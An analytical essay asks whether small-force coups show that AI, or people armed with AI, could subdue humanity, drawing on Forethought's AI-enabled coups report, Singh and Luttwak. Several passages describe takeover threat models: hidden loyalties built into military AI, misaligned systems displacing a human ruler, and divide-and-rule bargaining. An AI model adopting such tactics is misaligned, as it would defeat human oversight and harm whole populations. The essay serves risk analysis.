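# Does seizing one state show that all of humanity could be subdued?

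## What the argument from coups claims

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by people inside a state's military or political elite to seize its executive power, usually quickly and with few forces. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, mentions that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

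Cases like these appear in arguments about AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems gain control over all of humanity against human wishes. An obvious objection is that the systems, along with any people who helped them, would face some eight billion opponents and every army on earth. Coups seem to answer this objection, since ten soldiers in Ghana also faced a whole country. Whether the answer is a good one depends on what a coup shows, which people can interpret in several quite different ways.

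### What a coup captures

The political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared the definitions behind 14 earlier datasets and settled on a fairly strict definition of a coup. The target must be the chief executive, so a revolt by Nepalese police over bad food rations counted as a mutiny, not a coup. The attempt must be illegal and overt, but it need not be violent, and most coups are bloodless. The perpetrators must belong to the state apparatus, meaning the army, police, civil service and communications through which a government carries out its orders.

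That last condition matters most for the argument about AI. It excludes revolutions and civil wars, in which large numbers of people with no ties to the government do the fighting, and overthrows by foreign armies. Powell and Thyne do not count Idi Amin's removal from power in Uganda in 1979 as a coup, because Tanzania's military drove him out. They do count the overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953, despite the CIA's part in it, because Iranians carried it out. By this definition, the plotters of a coup already control part of the state apparatus and try to get the rest to obey them. They fail when it won't, as Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia did in 1962 when he could not win support throughout the military.

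Coup plotters want to take control of the state's monopoly of force, which a coup leaves in place while changing who directs it. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a body of people that successfully claims the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a particular territory. Other bodies may use force only as far as the state allows, and the state is the only one whose use of violence people generally obey and accept.

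Weber deliberately included territory in the definition, which means that the monopoly of force stops at the border. There are about 200 states, nine of them have nuclear weapons, and nobody holds a monopoly of force over all of them. Scholars of international relations call this condition international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can command them. It does not mean disorder, since states under anarchy trade, sign treaties and mostly leave each other alone. Weber himself used "anarchy" differently, for a world in which no institution used violence at all. *Politics as a Vocation* describes politics as a striving for power "either among states or among groups within a state". A coup settles a contest among groups within a state, but an AI takeover would also have to settle the contests among states.

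### AI-enabled coups and decisive advantage

An AI-enabled coup falls between an ordinary coup and an AI takeover. A person or small group seizes one state, using advanced AI in place of human supporters. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional Dr Reeves, whom the US government puts in charge of a central AI project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into everything they design, including the army's drones and tanks. The story ends after combat robots surround the White House and he declares himself head of state, so it covers the seizure of only one country.

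Some of Forethought's scenarios are not coups in Powell and Thyne's sense. In one, a head of state dissolves the legislature and keeps power for himself. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 such "self-coups" from their data. In another, the chief executive of an AI company, an outsider to the state apparatus, has his robots manufacture a private army of drones. The comparison relies on a historical record of insiders, which is much weaker evidence about someone who builds a new force from nothing.

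An AI-enabled coup can also turn into an AI takeover. If the systems that seize a state are misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers did not intend, Forethought thinks the human leader might hold power only until the systems take it for themselves. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that attempting a coup would make this easy, because the plotter has to trust the AI to carry it out and can hardly use other people to control it in the meantime.

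The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an actor's lead in technology and other means that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). An actor could have such an advantage and never use it. A coup plotter is in nearly the opposite position. The ten soldiers in Ghana won even though they could not have beaten the Ghanaian army. A good part of the appeal of the argument from coups is the hope or fear that an AI could likewise take over the world without first becoming stronger than the rest of it.

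### The inference, step by step

Set out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Small groups have repeatedly taken control of states whose armies and populations were vastly larger than they were.
2. Those groups could not have defeated the armies in open battle. So taking control of a large body of people does not require more force than that body has.
3. What holds for the people of one state holds for the people of all states together.
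4. An AI system, or a few people equipped with advanced AI, could do what the successful plotters did at least as well as they did it.
5. Therefore a small or outnumbered force could subdue humanity.

Historical evidence can settle the first premise and most of the second. The fourth is a forecast about technology, and Forethought says that its scenarios depend on systems much more capable than those of 2025. The third premise extends the argument from one state to all states. The scaling problem is the gap between capturing one state's apparatus and subduing many states that have no apparatus in common.

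The difficulty with the third premise is who the plotters would have to be. Sixty soldiers in each of 200 states would come to 12,000 people, about one in 700,000 of the world's population, which is still a small force. But even if every state could be seized by some small group, it would not follow that one small group could seize every state, just as it does not follow from every house having someone with a key that anyone has the key to every house. Plotters succeed from posts they already hold. The soldiers who took power in Ghana had no standing in the army of neighboring Togo, and if they had marched across the border they would have been an invading force by Powell and Thyne's definition, and presumably in the eyes of the Togolese.

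That supposition may be too generous. Coups have been rare in stable democracies, and Forethought gives the usual explanation, which is that soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. So the third premise contains two claims. The first is that every state, or at least every state that matters, could be seized in this way. The second is that a single actor could be in a position to carry out all the seizures, or could succeed with fewer. Anyone defending the premise must find a substitute for the shared apparatus that the world lacks.

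### Four versions of the argument

The direct version of the argument says that a few people can take a state, so a few people can take the world. It treats humanity as a very large country and offers no premise connecting the two claims. Supporting it would require evidence that what works against one government works about as well against many governments with independent commands. More examples of coups would not provide this evidence, because in each one only a single state apparatus changes hands. The relevant cases would be conquests, if any exist, in which a small force subdued many independent powers with no common command.

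In the two-step version, someone seizes the leading state and then uses it to dominate the rest. Forethought's coup report suggests that very rapid AI progress might give one country extreme dominance over all others, and that a coup there could then give the coup's leaders effective control of the world. The history of coups is evidence only about the first step, and even there one would want evidence about states like the United States or China, which do not much resemble Dahomey in 1967. The second step requires a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. A defender of this version would therefore have to show that the captured state has such an advantage or will soon get it, that its army and economy still function after the coup, and that other states fail to stop it in time.

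Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* illustrates how demanding this is on the economic route alone. A country could outgrow all the others if it had more than half of world output (the United States has about a quarter), accepted a temporary loss of income, and kept its technology from spreading to rivals by trade, copying, spying or theft. The essay argues that a coup could also help contain the technology, because a small group that controlled the country through obedient AI could block the profitable foreign sales through which it leaks out. The essay sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force. A commenter on the LessWrong copy thought that even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years or perhaps months, provided that the rest of the world neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo. That is a major condition,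 because it depends on what other states decide to do.

In the parallel version, many states are seized at about the same time, each from the inside. This version is the closest to a coup, because each seizure could be a coup in the strict sense and the taker never has to fight as a foreign power. AI makes it conceivable because copies of one system, unlike one group of officers, could hold posts in many governments and armies at once. Supporting this version would require evidence that copies of one system, or different systems able to cooperate, hold such posts in enough of the states that matter, and that they would act together.

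Suppose a seizure has an even chance of success in each of the nine nuclear powers. The chance that all nine succeed is 1 in 512 if the outcomes are independent, but 1 in 2 if a single hidden flaw or loyalty decides them all. Forethought describes a link like this within one country, where a single AI project might have designed most of the army's autonomous systems, so that a few weaknesses would compromise most of them. The parallel version requires the same kind of link between countries, including rivals. Past coups are a poor guide to whether that could happen, because human plotters never had copies of themselves in the chains of command of nine countries.

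The final, modest version of the argument is that coups refute one objection to world takeover, that a taker must have more force than everyone else combined. This does not imply that anyone could take over the world. If the objection is a general rule about groups of people, one well-documented coup, such as Ghana's, is enough to refute it. But an objector can adopt the narrower rule that a taker needs more force than everyone else combined unless it can capture a command that the others already obey. No coup is a counterexample to this rule, because in every coup there was such a command to capture. Giving up the general rule removes one reason to think takeover is impossible, but does not show how likely it is.

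All four arguments can use the same sentence, "ten soldiers took Ghana", so it is easy to slide from one to another in conversation. A reader might readily accept the modest version and still reject the direct one. The two-step version could be right even if the direct one is hopeless, because it relies on the strength of a captured state and doesn't require humanity to resemble a country.

### Seizing, holding and exterminating

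"Subdue" is a vague word too. It can mean seizing control, holding it, or killing everyone, and these need different evidence.

Coups are most useful as evidence about seizing power. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators seize power and keep it for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. By that test the Soviet coup of 1991 failed, because its leaders removed Gorbachev for only three days. Their project still applies the rule. When a coup attempt took place in Niger on 29 August 2026, the project entered it provisionally and put off recording the outcome for up to a week.

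Coups are also some evidence about holding power, though a week is a very low bar and the plotters do not always want to stay. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, its leaders arranged elections and barred members of the military from standing. Holding the world would mean preventing people in some 200 former states from rebuilding an armed force for as long as the taker wanted to remain in control. Forethought thinks AI could make a difference, because even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can desert, stall or strike. A ruler who replaced them all with loyal AI systems might stay in power indefinitely. That may be so, but the argument rests on what the technology could do, and past coups are not evidence for it because every ruler they put in office still depended on people.

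Coups provide no evidence about whether humanity could be exterminated. Plotters who take a capital need the garrison to follow orders, and clerks and telephone operators to turn up for work. A coup works by getting people to obey, which is why so many are bloodless. Killing everyone would not require anyone's obedience, but it would mean reaching people whom no government controls. An engineered disease might kill them all without anyone having to govern them. A person who thinks AI could wipe out humanity therefore needs evidence about weapons, pathogens and the means of spreading them.

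## What writers on AI takeover say about going from one state to the world

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's Forethought report on AI-enabled coups is mostly about how a small group could seize one country. They don't go straight from a case like the ten soldiers in Ghana to the whole of humanity. When they turn to the rest of the world, they add a separate premise, that the captured country might be far ahead of every other. One can doubt that premise, but by adding it they recognize that seizing one state doesn't by itself show that all of humanity could be subdued.

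### A few battalions in one army

Forethought comes closest to a general claim about small forces when it writes that coups have succeeded "with just a few battalions" (usually several hundred soldiers each), so a plotter who controlled part of an automated army might not need the rest of it. It makes the claim twice, both times with the condition that the battalions could keep other forces from intervening. In a coup, those other forces mostly belong to the same military, and the question is why they don't intervene.

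In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson argued that a minority of an army can be enough to seize power. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that two thirds of an army should beat one third. Davidson agreed, provided that the two thirds all know they are on the same side. If they don't, a plotter with a tenth of the army could storm the important buildings, frighten the senior commanders into silence and announce on the radio that the military supports him. Most of the soldiers may dislike him, but nobody contradicts the broadcast and it's dangerous to ask colleagues what they think, so each unit goes along because the others seem to be going along. Davidson thinks the same could work with machines. If a tenth of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter, and the other nine tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the tenth would be enough.

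Davidson's account explains why soldiers accept a new commander of their own army. It relies on soldiers of the same country not wanting to shoot their countrymen and having to live under whoever wins. A Chinese officer who hears on the radio that a general has seized Washington might believe it and still see no reason to obey the general. The nine tenths of forces that stay passive in a coup have no equivalent abroad either. It might be sensible to build military AI that stands still while people dispute who its own government is, but an army that stood still when foreigners attacked would be useless. So the account doesn't support the direct version of the argument, and Davidson offers it only as an account of coups.

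### How far ahead is the captured country?

Forethought goes from one state to the world by arguing that rapid progress might give extreme dominance to the country at the frontier of AI, currently the United States and possibly China later. It hedges this claim several times. The claim appears in a list of reasons why coups matter, next to the worry that a ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI. The report therefore falls under the two-step version, though tentatively.

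Estimates of how much work AI could do give the premise some support. Forethought calculates that if AI systems could match people for the same amount of computation, one AI project could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers, perhaps by 2030. The world's research and development workforce, across all fields, is equivalent to about 20 million full-time workers, so the project could have anywhere from a quarter as many workers to 2,500 times as many. Forethought concludes that such a project could put orders of magnitude more labour into military research, cyber attacks and strategic planning than the entire world does today.

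The word "today" matters here because a rival state in 2030 would not have to rely on the human researchers of 2025. If a second country had half as many AI workers as the first, and of the same quality, the first would have a two-to-one lead whether the totals were in the millions or the billions, which is hardly extreme dominance. The estimate shows how a project could overwhelm a government that had no comparable AI. To tell whether the project could also dominate other states, we need to know how far behind they are.

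Forethought has a reason to expect a large gap between the leading AI project and its competitors. Once AI is better than human experts at AI research, the leading project could use it to improve its own systems and might pull ahead quickly. This could well happen, but it is a claim about the speed of AI progress, and coups are not evidence for or against it.

The premise also makes the argument about the world more fragile than the argument about coups. Forethought says its analysis of coups does not depend on strong assumptions about the number of leading AI projects. The risk is higher with only one, but executives or officials could still abuse their positions if several companies had similar capabilities. That seems right for a single country, since a president can insist on obedient systems whoever supplies them, but it doesn't carry over to the world. If the similar projects are in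 different countries, no country has extreme dominance, and seizing one country does not give a person control of the others.

One method that Forethought describes for a coup with military AI wouldn't work on a foreign army's weapons, such as China's drones, because it relies on a head of state's authority over his own army. He might insist on his rights as commander-in-chief to get the army's AI designed to obey him personally. As Davidson pointed out on AXRP, he can do this openly because he can claim to be entitled to it.

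A hidden loyalty like the one Dr Reeves builds in could reach a foreign army that used the same AI, or weapons that the AI had designed. This would be the parallel version of the argument. But Davidson has doubts about whether it would work even at home. A modern army might run hundreds of different AI systems on hundreds of kinds of equipment, and it might be too hard for one group to make all of them secretly controllable. He also thinks that the American military might worry about Chinese spies in AI companies and check its systems accordingly. Presumably the Chinese military would be at least as suspicious of American AI.

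Hacking and a secret build-up of weapons would work better abroad than methods that require a post in the victim's government. But there they would be attacks by one state on another. The shared weaknesses that might let a hacker seize most of one army at once come from a common designer, and a rival that designed its own systems might not have them. A secret build-up depends on surprise, and once a swarm of tiny drones had taken the first capital, every other government would know about them. Those governments might still be unable to stop the drones if the technology were far enough ahead, but then the attacker would win because of its lead in technology, and the coup would only have decided who got to use it.

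### Taking the leading country first

When Davidson presented the report online, he went further than the report itself. He thought similar dynamics could let someone take over the world, and that the best strategy might well be to stage a coup first in the United States, or whichever country leads on superhuman AI, and then go on from there.

He added that the report's scenarios apply to AI takeover more or less unchanged. The comparison seems to be about who ends up in charge, a person or the AI systems themselves. It could be mistaken for the direct version because the scenarios are about one country and AI takeover is about all of them. He brings in the other countries through his suggestion about where to start.

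Finnveden, who also commented that a plotter has to trust the AI that carries out the coup, argued that a successful AI-enabled coup would leave much less risk of AI takeover afterwards, partly because it would end the race between developers inside the country. A reader objected that the race between countries would continue and would probably still be reckless.

Finnveden replied that AI must already be very capable by the time it can carry out a coup. If the country also had a big lead, its AI would probably soon be capable enough to end the international race too, and people willing to seize their own country would probably be willing to do that. But he conceded that "if the international race is very tight, that argument doesn't work."

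He was discussing how much danger would remain after a coup, not whether the coup's leaders could rule the world, but the concession applies to both questions. To end an international AI race against the other countries' wishes, a government has to be able to stop them from building advanced AI, and a government that can do that is already a good part of the way to dominating them. If the race is too tight for it to stop them, it can hardly rule them either.

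This is awkward for the two-step version, because a tight race could also help bring about the coup. Davidson's story on AXRP about a president with a loyal robot army begins with heightened tension between the United States and China and a rush to put AI into the military. The report likewise predicts that competition and crises will push armies to automate before safeguards are adequate. But a rival close enough in the race to make the United States rush may also be able to resist whoever then seizes control of the US military.

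The two steps are still compatible, because the rival might be close when the army automates and fall behind afterwards, or the generals might overestimate the rival. A coup could also happen without a rush to automate, if one project has the best AI in the world and a few people there keep it to themselves. Forethought thinks a single project with a large lead would make a coup considerably more likely. A coup could therefore come from a close race or a long lead, but only a long lead would put anyone in a good position to go on to the rest of the world. Evidence that militaries are automating in a hurry supports the claim that one state could be seized, but it doesn't support the further step to the world and might even count against it.

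The kind of seizure matters as well, because a would-be world ruler needs an army and an economy that still work afterwards. A president who slowly removes the checks on his own power is more likely to have them than a general who surrounds the palace. Davidson expects AI to make this slow kind of seizure more plausible, and he told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that leaders who do it often have a broad mandate from people discontented with the existing system. Powell and Thyne would not count most such cases as coups, so the record of coups by ten or sixty soldiers has little bearing on them.

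Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very large risk of an AI-enabled coup by their existing leaders, who already have much of the power they would need. If such coups happened in Washington, Beijing and Moscow, there would be three rulers, each with a loyal army and no reason to obey the other two. One person might then find it even harder to take over the world, because each ruler would be harder to remove from the inside.

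Davidson doesn't seem to expect one country to keep the technology to itself, either. When Filan suggested that AI companies could refuse to sell to the countries most at risk of a coup, Davidson replied that this might only delay the problem, since China would eventually develop its own powerful AI and sell it to autocracies that wanted it. This doesn't contradict the premise of extreme dominance, because a coup's leaders could perhaps still dominate the world, but it suggests they would have to act before China caught up.

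One reader of the report worried about "takeover-level" AI, meaning AI that could give whoever controlled it complete and permanent control over everyone else. This reader thought a government with such AI would seriously endanger everyone outside its borders, even without a coup. But the definition already assumes that the AI can take over the world, and it remains an open question whether any country will have such AI while its rivals have AI of their own. The reader also concluded that every country except the leader has an interest in preventing this.

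That is close to the objection to the two-step version, which some opponents of an American race for AI supremacy have made more directly. They argue that trying to dominate through AI may provoke other states to combine against the United States, and that even winning the race would not secure dominance, because leading the world also takes economic weight, legitimate institutions and cultural influence. A dictator with a robot army might not care much about legitimacy or culture. The risk of other states combining is harder to dismiss, and a coup would presumably increase it, since neighbours would be reluctant to trust a government that had just overthrown its own constitution.

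### Does a taker need more power than everyone else combined?

Davidson and his co-authors suggest that a captured state could have overwhelming power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, thinks nobody needs overwhelming power. He was answering a view he had heard from various people, including Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, who both research the future of AI.

In Kokotajlo's summary of this view, an entity that wants to take over the world needs more power than the rest of the world combined. It must therefore start with a lot of power, as the United States or China would, or grow in power much faster than everyone else for a while. Growth like that could happen if AI rapidly improved itself in one place, but the improvement is more likely to be spread fairly widely. Kokotajlo was paraphrasing things he had heard, and Grace and Christiano might well add more qualifications.

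He rejects the rule on historical grounds. His counterexamples are Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the sixteenth century, who in his view took over large regions with tiny forces and only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. These cases suit the argument better than coups do, because the conquerors held no posts in the states they attacked. He makes only the modest version of the argument. He says that the cases prove nothing about AI, but he thinks a takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people sometimes suppose.

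The two-step version is consistent with the rule that Kokotajlo attacks, because a person who captures the United States starts the second step with a lot of power. In Davidson's separate argument about economic growth, the leading country would end up producing more than all the others together, which is about as close to satisfying the rule as an economy can get. Someone who believes the rule can therefore still accept the two-step version, while someone who finds extreme dominance far-fetched might still be persuaded by Kokotajlo. These are separate ways around the scaling problem, so one may still hold if the other fails.

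Kokotajlo later wrote that many people he respected, including some at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, seemed to think an AI would need almost godlike powers to take over. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research for the Forethought report while working at Open Philanthropy. The view that takeover requires such powers may be why they invoke dominance when they discuss the rest of the world, though they don't say dominance is strictly necessary.

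Some of the disagreement may be about what "power" means. If it means the soldiers, money and weapons a group starts with, every coup by a small group breaks the rule within its own country. If it also includes whatever the group can get other people to do, the rule is nearly true by definition, because anyone who ends up ruling the world must by then have had more power than those still resisting.

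A more serious disagreement is over whether a state must start with more power than all the others combined, or can gain it by defeating them one at a time. Suppose there are ten states, one with a strength of 19 and nine with a strength of 9 each. If the nine unite at the start, they have 81 against 19, and the rule is right. But if they fight separately, and the strong state takes over the forces of each one it defeats without losing any of its own, then after four victories it has 55 and the remaining five have 45 between them. It now has more power than all of them combined, though it started with less than a fifth of the total.

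Even the winners of real wars suffer losses, and captured armies don't always obey, so a real taker would need a larger margin than the one in this example. With nuclear weapons, the arithmetic wouldn't hold at all. Still, the example shows that the two sides need to settle whether everyone else would combine in time, since their combined strength is a barrier only if they do.

Kokotajlo suspects that an AI could keep its opponents apart. He imagines some humans with AI advisers defeating other humans, rather than humans fighting robots. In his scenario, the advisers somehow become the real rulers by the end and use the people who obey them to put down those who don't. One defender of the coup report described a similar strategy of divide and rule, in which a misaligned AI offers greedy people more power and gains influence with each bargain. This does not fit neatly under any of the four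 versions. It is closest to the parallel one, except that the taker would have to win over separate people in separate states, who have their own interests and may change sides.

Outsiders have occasionally found partners like this before. Davidson mentioned on AXRP that rich American companies have sometimes arranged coups in very poor countries, the best-known example being the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic". He thinks such cases are pretty rare, and the difference in wealth was enormous, so they are weak evidence that anyone could find suitable partners in Moscow or Beijing. An AI with better information and more to offer might do better than a fruit company, but that argument depends on how persuasive AI could become rather than on the history of coups.

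Finnveden raised a related possibility in his exchange about the international race. After an AI-enabled coup, it might already be certain that the AI systems would eventually win, and they might keep the human leader in place for a while because that was convenient for international politics. He wasn't sure whether to call this a human takeover or an AI takeover. The AI systems would need the human leader only because they still had to deal with all the other countries after taking one.

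## Theory: why few can seize a state, and what is missing between states

Davidson's plotter with a tenth of an army can win because the other nine tenths misjudge one another. Davidson took this idea from a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh's account of coups and an older one by the strategist Edward Luttwak explain fairly precisely what a handful of soldiers rely on when they take over a country. We can then ask whether someone trying to take over the world could rely on the same things.

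### Why soldiers follow a coup they dislike

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh used data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and about 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. He concludes that a coup is a coordination game, which he defines as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's review, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Each person's choice then depends on what they expect everyone else to do. Drivers choosing a side of the road are in such a game, although they hardly care which side it is.

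Officers care who governs them, so Singh uses a version of the coordination game called the battle of the sexes, as the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In this game, a couple disagree about where to spend the evening, but each would rather go to the other's choice together than to their own choice alone. Similarly, one colonel might want to keep the president and another to remove him, but both would prefer almost any government to a firefight between their own battalions.

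Historian Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) contrasts this with the more familiar views of a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. But most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their politics had little to do with which side they took. They were thinking about their own futures and the soldiers under them, and they wanted to end up with the winner.

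Orbach counts Luttwak among those who see coups as battles, which seems a little unfair. In *Coup d'État*, the revised edition of a 1968 handbook, Luttwak (2016) says that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much. He thinks the plotters win because nearly everybody else does nothing. The two writers disagree about how much depends on tactics and how much on rumour, but both think the rest of the army decides the outcome.

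On AXRP, Davidson described a coup as a move from one stable set of expectations to another. Beforehand, soldiers who hate the president obey him because they expect their colleagues to arrest them if they don't, and the colleagues would do so for the same reason. Afterwards, soldiers obey the new ruler because of the same kind of expectation. Nobody has to change their mind about who ought to govern. This also helps to explain why many unpopular governments last. In the formal model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), officers who have seen a government survive one coup attempt know that it is fairly strong. Each of them may then hold back, however unhappy he becomes, because he expects nobody else to rebel.

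So the plotters have to change what soldiers expect. In an interview with WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that they should first make it unclear who is in charge, and then make it clear that they are. The broadcast should report a victory that has already happened, and it should be believable. Davidson's example of an unbelievable claim is that every person in the country has always supported the coup. Another method is to call the senior commanders to a meeting and tell them that they have all agreed to the coup. Some may have agreed and others may have been vague, but if nobody objects, each commander sees the others' silence. Singh calls this kind of bluff "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

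Expectations about whether soldiers will obey can work against the stronger side. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. As Orbach retells Singh's account, Yeltsin's people spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old generals whose troops were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers wouldn't obey, and they called off the attack on the parliament.

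Some cases fit Singh's account less well. German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but hardly anyone could believe this once it was known that Hitler had survived the bomb. In Tokyo in February 1936, some senior officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor, whose word soldiers regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress the revolt. Orbach takes both cases to show that ideology matters more than Singh allows. Turkish rebels in 2016 seized a major television station, as Singh would have advised, but the president answered them through an aide's iPhone. Rabinowitz adds a case from Ghana itself, where plotters in 1967 managed to confuse the senior officers, but some middle-ranking officers loyal to the government then arrested the plotters.

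I don't think these cases refute the coordination theory, but they do add something to it.

The German and Japanese cases suggest that people believe a claim of victory only if they can imagine obeying the person who makes it. German soldiers could not imagine obeying the plotters while Hitler lived, and Japanese soldiers could not imagine defying the emperor.

### A model with a hundred units

A simple model shows how few troops it takes to seize a state. Suppose an army has 100 units of equal strength, and each must back either the government or the plotters. A unit on the winning side gains b, which might be promotion or the goodwill of whoever rules. A unit on the losing side loses c, which might be its officers' freedom or lives.

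If a unit thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining it is worth pb − (1 − p)c, and staying with the government is worth (1 − p)b − pc. Joining is therefore better by (2p − 1)(b + c), which is positive when p is above one half, so the unit should join if it thinks the coup is more likely to succeed than fail. The sizes of b and c don't affect which side it picks, only how much it cares about picking correctly.

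Now suppose the plotters control two of the army's 100 units. The other 98 initially give the coup a 5% chance of success, so they are loyal. Before dawn the plotters arrest the chief of staff, take the main radio station and announce that the army has removed the president. Suppose the units think such a broadcast is ten times as likely from a coup that will succeed as from one that will fail. By Bayes' rule their estimate rises from 5% to about 34%, which is still too low for them to switch sides. Then several hours pass and no general contradicts the broadcast. If that silence is four times as likely when the coup is succeeding, the estimate reaches 68%, and all 98 units join the plotters.

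The plotters' announcement was false when they made it, but it had become true by midday because the government's own army supplied the 98% of the force that the plotters lacked.

The same arithmetic shows how fragile this is. If a respected general goes on air at noon and denies everything, and the units think his denial is ten times as likely if the coup is failing as if it is succeeding, their estimate that it will succeed drops from 68% to about 17% and they return to barracks. This is roughly why plotters hurry. Luttwak warns that any delay loses them both the people waiting to see what happens and the units that need time to assemble.

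We can add Orbach's point by letting a unit get extra satisfaction, d, from staying loyal, whoever wins. It then joins only if p is above 1/2 + d/(2(b + c)). If b + c is 10, a d of 2 raises the threshold to 60%, and a d of 8 raises it to 90%. If d is 10 or more, the unit stays loyal whatever p is. Luttwak thinks something like this protects Britain, where plotters might well seize power but would soon lose it, because officials and the public would insist on a legitimate government even if they had disliked the old one.

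### What a foreign army does with the news

Suppose the coup has succeeded and everyone on earth knows it. For units in the plotters' own army, p is now 1, so their choice is settled. A battalion in the country next door is in the same position as the Chinese officer who hears that a general has seized Washington. Its own government still rewards and punishes it, so it gains b by ignoring the new ruler and loses c by obeying him. The same incentive that led the plotters' countrymen to join therefore gives the battalion a reason not to.

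The foreign battalion's officers might change sides early if they believed something different, that the new ruler was probably about to conquer their country too. The model would then apply again. Armies do sometimes collapse this way. But the ruler can't cause such a collapse by announcing that he has taken his own capital. He has to convince people that he can defeat another state, and the best evidence for that is the ability to do it.

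Governments face a similar choice with different stakes. Suppose a government values its independence at 10, submission on tolerable terms at 4 and defeat after resisting at 0. Resisting is then worth 10 times its chance of success, so the government should resist whenever that chance is above 40%. At 45% it would fight even though it expected to lose, whereas a unit in the coup model would already have changed sides. The threshold depends on the terms offered. It falls to 10% if they are so bad that submission is worth only 1, and rises to 90% if they are generous enough to make submission worth 9.

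The chance r depends on how many other states resist, so this is also a coordination game. States that expect others to resist have a reason to resist too, and states that expect a general surrender have a reason to surrender early. A taker who could convince every government that the rest had given up might therefore achieve something like a worldwide coup. This is a real possibility, but it would be much harder to arrange than a coup in one state, because governments can communicate with each other without risking arrest, and because joining the winning side may mean losing their independence.

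### What plotters have and a world-taker lacks

Luttwak defines a coup as "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to take the rest from the government. He gives three preconditions for a coup: only a small part of the population takes part in politics, foreign powers have relatively little influence over the state, and the state has a political centre to seize. Together with Singh's theory, these preconditions suggest that a coup depends on five things, some of which exist between states to a greater extent than others.

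The most important condition is a single hierarchy. Luttwak compares the state apparatus to a machine in which people carry out an order if it comes from the proper source at the proper level. Plotters who seize the top positions can therefore use the rest of the apparatus. No such hierarchy connects states, so for officials in Jakarta an order from Paris does not come from the proper source, whoever gives it.

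There are partial exceptions, because some states depend on others. In 1956 Hungarian revolutionaries took control of their own army, police and radio but still lost, because the old government's main support had been the Soviet army. Luttwak says the revolution could have succeeded only in Moscow. The generals who overthrew President Diem of South Vietnam in 1963 understood this kind of dependence and sounded out the American embassy first. Luttwak thinks that without American support they would have been seizing "an empty symbol".

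A person who captured a great power might therefore also get some of its clients, and so need fewer than 200 seizures. It is hard to say how far this goes. Luttwak points out that a country which buys fighter jets needs years of spare parts from one of only six suppliers (the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and Sweden). A captured supplier could eventually ground its customers' air forces, but that wouldn't make their pilots obey its orders. This dependence also wouldn't help the person capture the suppliers themselves, five of which have nuclear weapons.

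Communications are probably more widely shared between states today than they were within Ghana in 1967, and everyone would hear about a coup in Washington within minutes. But a broadcast persuades soldiers because they know that the rest of their own army is listening and wondering what to do. Foreign soldiers would hear it as news, and they could check it against many other sources, which made trouble for the Turkish plotters even inside one country.

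The world has no focal capital either. Luttwak's nearest comparison is the Congo between 1960 and 1964, when the central government had lost most of the provinces. A coup in the capital would have won only a small fraction of the country, and plotters would have needed several more in places such as Stanleyville and Elizabethville. He thinks a coup in Washington in 1800 would have seized very little, since the federal government was then little more than an agent of the states. In Lebanon, a coup in Beirut would lead each religious community to take power in its own region with its own armed men. The world resembles Lebanon more than Ghana, and seizing the United Nations building in New York would give a group control of only the offices there.

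Penalties for backing the loser exist everywhere, but they normally come from one's own government, as the foreign battalion found. Soldiers' reluctance to fire on their countrymen doesn't protect foreigners, whom armies train to fight. Governments may be reluctant to start a war for other reasons, above all if the enemy has nuclear weapons, but that reluctance can restrain an attacker as much as his victims.

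Rulers who fear coups try to create this sort of division at home. They keep a presidential guard, a regular army and perhaps a tribal militia, with no joint headquarters, and have separate agencies spy on all of them. Luttwak says that in such countries a birthday party can arouse suspicion if officers from different forces attend it. South Korea, he writes, did the opposite in 1977, when it merged three military security organisations into one, under American pressure, to improve coordination. Two years later an assassin killed President Park, and the general in charge of the merged command used it to seize power. Luttwak is sure that the general couldn't have done so against two competing organisations.

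By this standard, the world is very well protected against a coup, though nobody designed it to be. It has about 200 separate armed forces. Most share no headquarters, and many spy on each other.

However, Quinlivan (1999) studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria guarded against coups and argued in *Coup-Proofing* that such measures reduce the military power of a country's forces. Luttwak blames the same lack of coordination for many Arab defeats. The world's armies would presumably have similar trouble if they had to fight a common enemy. Their separation makes them hard to capture together, but it also means they could not use all of their combined strength.

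### Balancing, bandwagoning and distance

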